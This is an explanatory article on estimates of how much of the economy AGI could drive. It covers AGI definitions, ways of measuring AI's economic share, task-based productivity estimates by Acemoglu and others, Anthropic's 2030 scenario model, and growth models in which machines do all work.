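# How Much of the World Economy Could AGI Drive? Estimates, Forecasts and Measurements

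## What it means for AGI to drive part of the economy

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that could do most or all of the work people do for pay, or at least the part they do by thinking. Several large companies are trying to build it, and economists have begun to study how it would affect output, wages and growth. If AI progress speeds up for a few years, AGI arrives, and firms and governments put it to work, how much of the world's output would depend on it?

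No estimate has the support of most economists. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that published forecasts of what AI will add to yearly growth over the coming decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. The forecasts differ mainly because forecasters disagree about which work AI can do, how fast institutions will adopt it, and whether it can do research. They also differ because people use "how much of the economy" to mean at least five different quantities, and within a single economy the largest can be more than ten times the smallest.

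### What counts as AGI

The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI did not say how to count the work, and the threshold for "most" would depend on whether it is measured by hours, wages or number of occupations.

Economists tend to use more demanding definitions of AGI. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of growth theory, defines it as the ability to do all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) uses a broader definition, in which AGI makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with compute, the processing power of chips. That includes plumbing and nursing as well as desk work, so the choice of definition considerably affects estimates of how much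 of the economy AGI could drive.

Other definitions of AGI are financial. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed, so the companies needed a test for AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how this clause changed. Under a 2023 agreement that the press later uncovered, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to earn its first investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion in total. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any claim to AGI. In April 2026 they agreed payment terms that no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress, which Willison considers the end of the clause. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new statement of principles, from the same month, also emphasizes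 AGI less than its charter did.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, prefers a test based on economic growth. He said AGI will have arrived when the developed world is growing at, say, 10 percent (GeekWire, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella has a formula to gauge the long-term success*, 2025).

These money tests set very different thresholds. *AI and Future Growth* (2026), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, puts US output in 2026 at about $32 trillion. A total profit of $100 billion is about 0.3 percent of that, so OpenAI could have met the contract's test while AI accounted for very little of the economy. Nadella's 10 percent is more than three times the US growth rate in 2024. Defining AGI by that growth rate also assumes the answer to how much growth AGI would bring. Only a definition based on capability is useful for estimating how much AGI would add. Such definitions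 share the idea of AI that can do most or all economically valuable work, at least the cognitive part, as well as people.

### The national accounts in brief

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Real GDP adjusts this figure for price changes, and world GDP is the sum across countries. Most of the estimates below cover only the United States or the rich countries, so applying them to the world requires an assumption about how fast AI spreads.

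The word "final" does a lot of work here. When a law firm buys AI services to review contracts, statisticians do not add the AI company's sales to the law firm's, because the client's bill already covers both. They add up *value added*, which is each firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms and uses up. Most AI production is at present an input of this kind. (GDP also misses much that people value, free services included.)

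All value added becomes someone's income. The labour share goes to workers, and the capital share goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and other such assets. The labour share and the growth rate of output per person have both stayed roughly constant over the industrial era. Trammell and Korinek call these regularities the Kaldor facts, after the economist who identified them in 1957, and ask under what conditions AI would break them.

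Productivity comes in two versions. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. In the United States it grew by about 1.5 percent a year through the 2010s, roughly half its pace in the boom of 1995–2004, according to Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*. Total factor productivity (TFP) is whatever output growth remains after subtracting the part that extra labour and extra capital explain:

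growth of output = TFP growth + (capital share × growth of capital) + (labour share × growth of labour)

A firm that buys each worker a second machine raises its labour productivity, but it raises total factor productivity (TFP) only if it produces more with the same workers and machines.

### Five answers from one economy

The share of an economy that AI drives depends on how it is measured. Suppose an economy has an output of 100, AI companies' value added is 2, and AI does 30 percent of all tasks. Output is 10 percent higher than it would have been without AI, and AI supplies 1 percentage point of this year's 3 percent growth. AI's share is then 2 percent by AI companies' value added, 30 percent by tasks, about 9 percent by the output that would be lost without AI, and 33 percent by contribution to this year's growth.

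The 2 percent is the AI industry's share of value added. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate a similar measure for the real United States by imagining every data centre and AI laboratory on an island that imports labour and electricity and exports AI services. The island's GDP is its final products minus its imports. In 2025 it produced about $110 billion of computing for training and research, which they treat as investment, and $164 billion of AI services, and it imported about $23 billion of power and labour. That leaves about $250 billion, or roughly 0.8 percent of US GDP. The estimate is rough because they lacked data on how companies divide their computing between developing models and serving users, and assumed an even split.

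People can depend heavily on something they spend little on. Americans spent 43 percent of their incomes on food in 1909 and spend 11 percent today, while buying more calories, according to the article *What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?* (2025). They still need food as much as they did then. If AI becomes very cheap, the AI industry could likewise remain a small share of spending while everyone else depends on it.

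The share of tasks that AI automates does not translate into output at a fixed rate. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model in which growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of economically useful tasks. That 30 percent depends on how the tasks are weighted. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent. Jones's figure is a total rather than a yearly rate, and the two models also differ in how much the tasks that people still do limit the rest of the economy.

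The 9 percent comes from the level gain, which is how far output is above the no-AI path, the output the economy would have had without AI. If output is 100 and is 10 percent above that path, the path is at 90.9, so 9.1 of the 100 would be missing without AI. Of the five, the level gain is the closest to what most people mean by "depends on", but nobody can observe the no-AI path, so every level gain comes from a model. It also differs from the effect of switching AI off overnight. An economy that had let its human translators go would produce less after a sudden outage than if it had never had machine translation.

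The 33 percent is AI's contribution to this year's growth. It can be large even when AI has barely raised the level of GDP, because gains take time to accumulate. At one extra percentage point of growth a year, this economy needs almost ten years to get 10 percent above its no-AI path. The figure can also include spending on new data centres, which counts towards GDP whether or not the data centres ever produce anything useful.

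The fifth quantity, the share of income that goes to the capital doing the work, depends on who owns the machines and what the owners can charge, so it cannot be derived from the other four. Theory also predicts the largest AGI share for this quantity. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of GDP converges to zero as compute expands, so AGI would eventually drive nearly all of the economy by this measure.

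Forecasters rarely report all five. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, tabulates published forecasts, with separate columns for measures such as added growth, labour share and employment. For Goldman Sachs's March 2023 forecast, he lists added growth of 1.5 percent a year and marks labour share as "not discussed".

One model gives most of them side by side. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from an institute at the AI developer Anthropic, simulates the US economy to 2030 under three sets of assumptions, without assigning them probabilities. In the model, without AI, the economy grows 2 percent a year and 40 percent of income goes to capital.

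| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects, percent of all tasks | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| GDP above the no-AI path, percent | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| The same gain as a percentage of actual GDP (calculated) | 1.6 | 7.7 | 24.5 |
| GDP growth, percent a year | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Part of that growth above the no-AI rate, percent (calculated) | 17 | 63 | 87 |
| TFP above the no-AI path, percent | 0.7 | 3.1 | 13.4 |
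| Capital share of income, percent | 40.6 | 43.9 | 54.8 |

In the extreme scenario, AI accounts for about a quarter of output, 30 percent of tasks and 87 percent of growth. Capital receives 55 percent of income, but this overstates the income from AI's own machinery because it includes income from other capital, such as warehouses and trucks. The change in income is more informative than the share. Nearly all of the gain goes to owners of capital, whose income ends up 81 percent higher than it would have been without AI, while total labour income ends up less than 1 percent higher.

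The TFP row is also easy to misread. The TFP gain of 13 percent and the GDP gain of 32 percent come from the same run of the same model, so they are not rival forecasts. GDP rises more than TFP because higher returns attract investment, which raises the capital stock to 56 percent above its no-AI path. In log points, which can be added, TFP contributes about 13 and extra capital about 20, while higher unemployment subtracts about 5. The total of 28 log points equals a GDP gain of 32 percent.

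### Levels and rates

A growth rate is hard to picture. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas suggest starting from the other end, with how much richer people will be in 15 years, and only then working out the rate. Output that ends up *L* times as large after *T* years has grown by *L*^(1/*T*) − 1 a year. Doubling in 15 years takes only 4.7 percent a year, as Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, calculate, and 16.6 percent a year means ten times the output in 15 years and a hundred times in 30. The same formula gives the other rows here:

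| Growth a year | Time to double | After 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7 percent | 15 years | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10 percent | 7.3 years | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6 percent | 4.5 years | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 51 times | 2,600 times |

Harford (2025) notes in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that even 7 percent annual growth, well short of the boldest forecasts, doubles an economy every decade. Moll and Imas bet that most people would predict lower growth rates if they started by estimating the economy's future size. That is a guess about psychology, and the arithmetic doesn't rule out any growth rate, but it does show how large an economy a forecast of 30 percent a year implies.

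If growth starts slowly, it has to be faster later for the economy to double in the same time. For example, if the economy grows 2 percent a year for the first five years, it would have to grow 6.1 percent a year over the next ten to double within 15 years.

People who write about AI and growth often confuse total gains over a period with yearly growth rates. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimates a productivity gain of 0.71 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percent a year. Scenarios by Anton Korinek have GDP growth reaching 18 percent a year, roughly 250 times that yearly rate (somewhat less after subtracting ordinary growth). AI Frontiers puts the difference at 25-fold because it compares Acemoglu's ten-year total with Korinek's yearly rate. A decade of growth at 18 percent a year would multiply output by more than five.

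The distinction also matters after the boom ends. A technology may lift output onto a higher path without changing the long-run growth rate, which economists call a level effect, or it may raise the growth rate permanently. Suppose AI lifts output by 10 percent over ten years and then adds nothing more. In year eleven, AI's share of growth falls to zero, while its share of output stays at 9 percent.

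### The long record

The world economy grew by about 0.1 percent a year on average in the seventeen centuries before 1700, according to *What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?*. The rate was 0.5 percent between 1700 and 1820, had reached 1.9 percent by the end of the nineteenth century, and averaged 2.8 percent in the twentieth. These rates are for total output, so they include population growth.

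Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, as Jones (2026) stresses in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time, and none of them visibly changed the long-run rate.

People who expect explosive growth cite the growth record for the world, while sceptics cite the American one. Trammell and Korinek see no reason to insist that growth cannot speed up again, since it has done so before and constant growth is a recent anomaly. But some forecasts expect it to speed up much faster than it did in the past. The growth rate took more than two centuries to rise 28-fold, from 0.1 to 2.8 percent, and these forecasts have it rising another elevenfold, to 30 percent, in about a decade.

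The steady American growth trend is hard to interpret. Perhaps AI, like electricity, will not change the growth rate. Or perhaps, as Conversable Economist suggests, the economy needed a series of inventions such as electricity just to keep growing at 2 percent. If so, growth without AI would be slower than the historical trend, and AI could supply most of the growth even if the overall rate never changes.

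## Estimates built up from tasks

The simplest way to estimate AI's level gain is to divide the economy into tasks, work out how much cheaper AI makes each one, and add up the savings. Acemoglu used this method to estimate a gain of 0.71 percent over ten years, but it has also produced estimates seventeen times higher. The method needs four inputs, and economists disagree about three of them.

### Hulten's theorem

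Suppose that reviewing contracts takes up 5 percent of everything an economy spends on production, and that AI makes it 20 percent cheaper. If firms went on producing exactly the same things, they would save 20 percent of 5 percent, which is 1 percent of all costs. They could use the freed workers and equipment to produce about 1 percent more. Write *s* for a task's share of spending and *a* for the fraction by which AI cuts its cost. Adding up over all tasks gives:

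TFP gain ≈ *s*₁*a*₁ + *s*₂*a*₂ + … = share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving on them

Firms will also change what they do once some tasks get cheaper, perhaps by having more contracts reviewed. When cost changes are small, these adjustments add very little to the total gain, because firms that had already chosen the cheapest mix of tasks had no profitable switch left to make. The economist Charles Hulten proved the general result in 1978. It lets economists estimate the gain from spending shares and cost savings alone, without knowing how tasks fit together, provided that markets are efficient and that doubling all inputs doubles output.

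The theorem holds exactly only for tiny changes. When AI makes a task much cheaper, the task's share of spending also changes. If firms cannot easily replace one task with another, the share shrinks, and each further saving applies to a smaller base. The error is modest even for large gains, and it matters far less than disagreements about the inputs. In the extreme scenario modeled by Korinek and colleagues, the formula gives a TFP gain of 14.4 log points, while the full model gives 12.6.

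### Acemoglu's inputs

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to AI. The paper first circulated in 2024, and its inputs date from that year and the year before. He split the share of affected tasks into two numbers and the cost saving into two more:

TFP gain = exposed share of GDP × share worth automating × labour saving × labour share of costs

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071

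The exposed share is the part of GDP that comes from tasks AI could do. It rests on work by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who in 2023 rated tasks by how much of each a language model could handle. The share worth automating comes from a 2024 study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision (AI that interprets images). They found that, at the costs of the time, US firms would gain from using AI for only 23 percent of the vision tasks it could do.

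Acemoglu estimated the labour saving by averaging the results of two studies. In one, an AI assistant raised the output of customer-service agents by 14 percent, and in the other, ChatGPT made professionals 40 percent faster at writing tasks. The last input is labour's share of the cost of the exposed tasks, 57 percent, which is included because the saving applies only to labour.

Multiplying the factors in pairs makes the result easier to judge. In this estimate, AI affects 4.6 percent of GDP over the decade and makes that part about 15 percent cheaper.

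### Changing one input at a time

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) kept Acemoglu's formula and labour share but changed the other three inputs. The last column here shows the result of changing only one of Acemoglu's inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | TFP gain over ten years if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 20 percent | 60 percent | 2.1 percent |
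| Share worth automating | 23 percent | 50 percent | 1.5 percent |
| Labour saving | 27 percent | 40 percent | 1.0 percent |
| Labour share of costs | 57 percent | 57 percent | 0.7 percent |
| All together | | | 6.8 percent |

None of the changes is extreme, but their effects multiply, raising the gain almost tenfold to 0.68 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel also calculated the gain using all the lowest values they found in the literature, which gave 0.07 points a year, and all the highest, which gave 1.24.

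Exposure makes the most difference, and the case for raising it to 60 percent is the weakest. That figure comes from a study that rated the abilities each job requires rather than the tasks it involves. The figure is also a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is similar to the share of GDP. The studies they cite that rated tasks directly put exposure at only 18.5 to 20 percent.

The same set of ratings can lead to very different estimates. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025), of the Penn Wharton Budget Model research group, started from the same ratings as Acemoglu and arrived at 40 percent of GDP. Eloundou's team had sorted tasks into five bands and given a score of 0.5 to the middle one, where AI could do 50 to 90 percent of a task. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took that score to mean that AI could do 50 percent of the task, and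 left the whole band out because he was counting only tasks of which AI could do more than half. Arnon included the band at 70 percent. Most of the twofold difference in the estimated gain therefore comes from how they read the scoring scale, rather than from a dispute over any fact about AI.

Aghion and Bunel argue more convincingly that the share worth automating would stay at 23 percent for ten years only if AI got no cheaper. In Svanberg and colleagues' own projections, the share rises to about 50 percent within ten years if costs fall by 22 percent a year, which was roughly the recent trend in the price of computing, and to about 80 percent if costs halve every year. Aghion and Bunel also doubt that a study of computer vision applies to generative AI, which does a much wider range of work.

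The estimated labour saving depends on which experiments are included. Acemoglu left out a trial in which programmers with an AI assistant worked 56 percent faster, because the task was narrowly defined. Aghion and Bunel included it. They also used the gain of about 25 percent that the customer-service agents reached after a few months, instead of the 14 percent gain in the first month.

Records of actual use give higher figures than any of these experiments. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post comparing the two approaches, reports that Anthropic's Economic Index puts AI's contribution at 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year within the same accounting framework. The index is a series of studies of how people use Anthropic's AI model, Claude. But people choose to use Claude where it helps them, so these records probably overstate what AI would save on an average task.

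Aghion and Bunel compared their estimate with the gains from two earlier technologies. Labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points a year in Europe when factories electrified in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer and internet boom that began in the mid-1990s. In TFP terms, the gains were about 0.9 and 0.5 points, according to the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026). Aghion and Bunel's estimate for AI, 0.68 points, lies between the two. The comparison supports their estimate only if AI turns out to be the same kind of technology.

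### Adoption and the larger institutions

Acemoglu's formula gives a total for the decade but not how it builds up from year to year. Arnon estimated the yearly path by assuming that AI will spread through workplaces as earlier technologies did. Computers, the internet and cloud services followed a similar curve, reaching 40 to 50 percent of workers by the end of their first decade and spreading more slowly after that. On this path, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025 and about 0.2 points at its peak in 2032, after which its contribution fades. TFP and GDP are 1.5 percent higher by 2035 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075. This is almost entirely a level effect, though growth stays higher by less than 0.04 points a year because the sectors that use AI most also grow faster than the rest.

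Economists at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, apply Acemoglu's framework sector by sector and vary the speed of adoption (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025). They attribute the variation in published estimates to different models and assumptions. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* estimates that AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in countries with a lot of finance and information technology, such as the United States and Britain, depending on how fast firms adopt it. In Italy and Japan the range is 0.2 to 0.8 points. Conversable Economist reports that the top figure requires AI to spread as fast as mobile phones did and also to gain new abilities.

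Labour productivity usually rises by more than TFP because firms also invest in more equipment. With the capital share of one third that the World Bank uses for such conversions, 1.3 points of labour productivity growth equals about 0.9 points of TFP growth. A later OECD paper, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), projected gains for 65 US industries and gave the same 0.9 points a year as its upper estimate of what AI could add to TFP growth. OECD economists had earlier estimated 0.3 to 0.7 points, according to Conversable Economist's *How much will AI increase productivity* (2025).

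Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani estimate that AI could eventually automate about 25 percent of work tasks in rich countries. If firms adopt it widely over ten years, they estimate that annual US labour productivity growth would rise by 1.5 percentage points. People usually cite this figure, but the bank's own forecast for US growth in 2034 includes only 0.4 points from AI. Briggs and Kodnani give two reasons for the gap. Ordinary forecasts already assume a steady flow of new technology, so adding all of AI's contribution would count some of it twice. Productivity growth from other sources has also been slowing.

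The World Bank took the range of published estimates, rather than building its own from tasks, and calculated what they would mean for the world economy. In its baseline, global TFP grows by 0.8 percent a year. One scenario adds 0.6 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2039, the midpoint of the published estimates, and a more optimistic one adds a full point. In a "transformative" scenario, TFP grows by about 2.7 percent a year, matching the strongest decade on record. By the end of 2039, output in the three scenarios would be about 9, 15 and 30 percent above the baseline (calculated from these rates).

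Only the transformative scenario takes world growth in the 2030s above 3.6 percent a year, the Bank's figure for the economy's sustainable growth rate in the 2000s. The scenarios' growth rates are upper bounds because the Bank assumes that poor countries gain as much as rich ones. It considers this assumption especially optimistic, since poor countries have fewer jobs exposed to AI and less of the infrastructure it needs.

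### Which estimates freeze AI's abilities

Most of these forecasts let adoption grow while AI itself improves little or not at all.

| Estimate | Extra growth a year | What improves during the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points of TFP | Nothing |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 points of TFP | AI gets cheaper, but it can do no more tasks and saves no more on each |
| Arnon | At most about 0.2 points of TFP | The average saving rises from 25 to 40 percent over several decades |
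| Goldman Sachs, United States | 1.5 points of labour productivity | Adoption only |
| OECD, United States and Britain | 0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity | Adoption, and AI's abilities in the most optimistic case |
| World Bank | 0.6, 1.0 or about 1.9 points of TFP | Depends on the studies it draws on |

Acemoglu's estimate therefore assumes that AI's abilities and prices stay roughly where they were in 2023. Goldman Sachs also set its 25 percent figure that year. Arnon published in 2025 but used the 2023 ratings to decide which tasks AI can do, and the trial behind the 40 percent gain in writing speed used GPT-3.5, the model that powered ChatGPT when it launched in 2022. These calculations estimate what the AI of 2023 would add to the economy if firms spent a decade or more putting it to use. They have little bearing on AGI, which would by definition expand the exposed share to include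 all cognitive work.

Jones and Tonetti, who studied automation in the US economy since 1950, argue that most of the saving from automating a task comes after the switch, whereas most of these forecasters treat the saving as happening once. A firm hands a task to a machine at about the point where the machine costs the same as the worker, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. Machines then improve faster than people do, by 3 percentage points a year or more in Jones and Tonetti's estimate. At 3 points a year, the machine would cost about a quarter less than the worker after ten years. An experiment that compares workers with and without an AI tool in a single year cannot measure these later savings.

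### Inside Anthropic's scenario model

Korinek and colleagues let AI's reach, use and savings grow between 2026 and 2030. Their modest, substantial and extreme scenarios use the same equations and start from the same estimates of AI's reach and use in mid-2026.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work within AI's reach, percent of all labour tasks | 14 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
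| Part of that work done with AI, percent | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Cost saving each time AI does it, percent (calculated) | 26–36 | 26 | 36 | 55 |
| Part of AI use that replaces the worker, percent | | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | | 50 | 25 | 0 |

In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs and employ 62 percent of workers. Everyone else, from electricians to cooks, keeps working as before. Each task consists of many separate pieces of work, such as individual contract reviews, and AI takes them over one by one, so it handles some contracts but not others.

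AI's reach, its use and its savings determine the TFP gain, through Hulten's theorem. For the substantial scenario:

0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

The 0.60 is labour's share of income, and the 0.45 is the cost saving of 36 percent in log points. The modest scenario's inputs multiply to 0.0072, close to Acemoglu's 0.0071, but the gain arrives by 2030 instead of over ten years. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator that accepts readers' own values, lists the two papers' inputs side by side and converts the results to yearly rates. The three scenarios come to 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points of TFP growth a year.

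Whether AI replaces a worker or helps one doesn't affect TFP, since the cost saving is the same, but it greatly affects who receives the money. When AI takes over a task completely, the whole wage bill for that task goes to the owners of the machines, even if the firm saves only 1 percent by switching. New tasks move some of the work back to people. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that from 1987 to 2017 the US economy created about half as many new tasks as it automated. The modest scenario uses that ratio, while in the extreme scenario AI creates no new work for people.

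The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so if contract reviews become 10 percent cheaper, firms order only about 5 percent more of them. Roughly half of the labour saved is then no longer needed for contract reviews. The low elasticity also means that the tasks people still do limit how much the whole economy gains when other tasks become cheaper.

AI that does work on its own needs chips, buildings and power, so demand for capital rises. In the model, the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent increase in what owners can charge for its use. The model also accounts for a richer economy spending more on research, which adds less than 1 percent to output per worker by 2030.

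The last part of the model follows people who lose their jobs. Each year, wages in cognitive occupations fall by half of the remaining distance to the level that would keep everyone employed, and in the meantime firms lay people off. These workers can look for jobs outside their own group of occupations, but in the modest scenario this search is assumed to be only 17 percent as effective as searching within the group, based on how often job-seekers switched in the past. The assumed figure falls to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, because office workers may find it harder to become electricians or mechanics when many of them try at once.

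### Results for 2030

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page on which readers can change the assumptions, puts the economy at $34.1, $36.3 or $44.4 trillion in 2025 dollars for GDP gains of 1.6, 8.3 and 32.4 percent. By 2030, growth in the substantial scenario is slightly faster than the 4.7 percent the US economy grew in 1999, the fastest year of the dot-com boom. Growth in the extreme scenario is 15.4 percent, more than three times the 1999 rate. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so economic data for 2026 could not be used to distinguish them.

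| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share of income, percent | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Wages in cognitive occupations, percent above the no-AI path | 0 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Wages in other occupations, percent above the no-AI path | 0 | 1.1 | 5.9 | 33.6 |
| Unemployment, percent of all workers | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Unemployment, percent of cognitive workers | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |

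In the modest scenario, four years of AI progress add about as much to the economy as ten months of ordinary growth. In the substantial scenario, almost as much income shifts from labour to capital in four years as did in the US economy in the four decades after 1980. In the extreme scenario, total unemployment rises above its peak after the 2008 financial crisis, while electricians and cooks earn a third more than they would have without AI. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring cognitive workers' income to its no-AI level would cost about 9 percent of GDP, close to what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together.

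Whether workers mainly lose pay or jobs depends on how quickly wages adjust, and economists do not agree on that speed. In the extreme scenario, if wages for cognitive work could fall at once, they would end up 42 percent below the no-AI path, and almost everyone would keep a job. If they adjusted very slowly, 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. The speed of adjustment affects GDP less, with gains between 29 and 37 percent.

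Even in the extreme scenario, AI does a little under half of all cognitive work by 2030. If it did all of it, at that scenario's cost saving of 55 percent, TFP would be about 30 percent higher by the paper's equation (calculated), before counting the effect of extra investment. By this method, AGI that did only cognitive work would bring a large gain but not explosive growth, unless the machines kept getting cheaper or learned to do physical work too.

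### If capital is scarce

Korinek and colleagues find the supply of capital the hardest of their assumptions to determine. They neither measured it nor varied it between scenarios, so they reran the model with other values. A supply elasticity of 1 means the capital stock grows by only 1 percent when its price rises by 1 percent, and "unlimited" means investors supply any amount at the old return.

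| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 (main case) | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial: GDP above the no-AI path, percent | 6.4 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Substantial: average wage above the no-AI path, percent | −1.6 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Extreme: GDP above the no-AI path, percent | 21.3 | 32.4 | 37.2 | 43.3 |
| Extreme: average wage above the no-AI path, percent | −9.2 | 9.7 | 18.3 | 30.1 |

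Scarce capital removes a third of the extreme scenario's GDP gain and turns a rise in average wages into a fall. Equipment becomes expensive, so workers who have lost tasks to AI miss the gain they would normally get from working with more and cheaper equipment. The outcome is even worse when AI replaces many people while saving little on each task. In one such case, GDP rises by 7.2 percent, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain.

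The main case looks generous about how much capital will be available. Korinek and colleagues concede that it implies more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They defend it by arguing that AI mostly needs computing equipment, which companies can finance on world markets and build in a year or two. But in the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. Since capital in the model is worth about 3.5 years of output, the extra capital comes to nearly two years of US GDP, or roughly $65 trillion, and almost all of it would have to be added between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. Even with an elasticity of 1, the figure is close to $40 trillion, so the extreme scenario depends as much on investment as on AI.

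### What the scenarios leave out

Of the things the model leaves out, robotics would add the most to output. AI affects only cognitive tasks in the model, which is the main reason Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. Capable robots would also threaten the occupations where wages rise by a third in the model.

On the downside, the model leaves out recessions, financial crises and catastrophic risks from AI. People who lose their jobs spend less, which can cost other people their jobs. The model leaves out this effect too, though it could be considerable with 12 percent of workers unemployed. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* adds political obstacles, such as opposition to data centres and demands for a pause in AI development.

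The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so the range from 1.6 to 32 percent is not a forecast, and its midpoint is not a best estimate. Anthropic reports that some economists who reviewed a draft considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one already understates what the data show. Some also questioned whether the occupations most exposed to AI will shrink at all.

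Anthropic's economics team built the model, and Anthropic sells AI, so it benefits when businesses and investors expect a great deal from the technology. The estimate that 14 percent of work was within AI's reach in mid-2026 also comes from records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's own product. But the paper publishes every equation and input, so a sceptic can replace any value, including the 14 percent, and see how much the result changes.

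## Growth models in which machines can do all work

If AI did all cognitive work at the cost savings in Anthropic's extreme scenario, productivity would rise by about 30 percent and then stop rising. Economists who think explosive growth (usually defined as 30 percent a year or more) is possible rely on a different mechanism. Once machines can do every job, including building more machines, the workforce can grow as fast as the economy can invest. Growth could then be 3 percent a year or 30 percent, depending on how much people save and how much the machines cost.

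### Diminishing returns

In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, output depends on capital, labour and technology. If the number of workers and the technology stay fixed, each new machine adds less than the one before, because the same workers must run more machines. With capital's share of income at one third, doubling the capital stock raises output by only 26 percent, while the cost of replacing worn-out machines doubles.

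Suppose people save 25 percent of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Capital grows until replacing what wears out takes up all the saving, which happens when the stock is worth five years of output (25 divided by 5). In Anthropic's model, US capital is worth about 3.5 years of output. From there, saving could raise output by about 20 percent in total before growth stopped. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2025) draws the standard conclusion that lasting growth requires better technology.

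### Machines that build machines

A machine that can do everything a worker does removes this limit, because each new machine brings its own operator. Trammell and Korinek write the extreme case, in which machines replace workers perfectly, as

output = *A* × capital + *B* × labour

As capital accumulates, the labour term becomes too small to matter. Economists call the remainder, output = *A* × *K*, the AK model, where *K* is capital. Doubling the capital stock now doubles output, however large the stock already is. If people invest a share *s* of output and a share *d* of capital wears out each year, then

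growth rate = *s* × *A* − *d*

*A* is the yearly output of one dollar's worth of machines. Trammell and Korinek also describe it as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. With the same saving of 25 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, the formula gives:

| *A* | Time a machine takes to produce its own value | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3 years | 3 percent |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 7.5 percent |
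| 1 | 1 year | 20 percent |
| 1.4 | About 9 months | 30 percent |

Full automation doesn't guarantee explosive growth. If machines do all the work and *A* is 0.33, the economy grows about as fast as the world economy did in the twentieth century. Even if people saved all output, it would grow by only 28 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek expect automation to speed up growth dramatically unless people save almost nothing or *A* is very low. But 0.33 is slightly more than the United States produces per unit of capital today, even with workers' help (1 divided by 3.5, or 0.29).

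*A* depends mainly on what the machines cost. A robot that costs $150,000 and does $50,000 worth of work a year has an *A* of 0.33. At a price of $50,000, it would have an *A* of 1. Growth also depends on how long machines last, and chips go out of date faster than buildings. If capital lost 20 percent of its value each year instead of 5 percent, growth at an *A* of 1 would fall from 20 percent to 5 percent.

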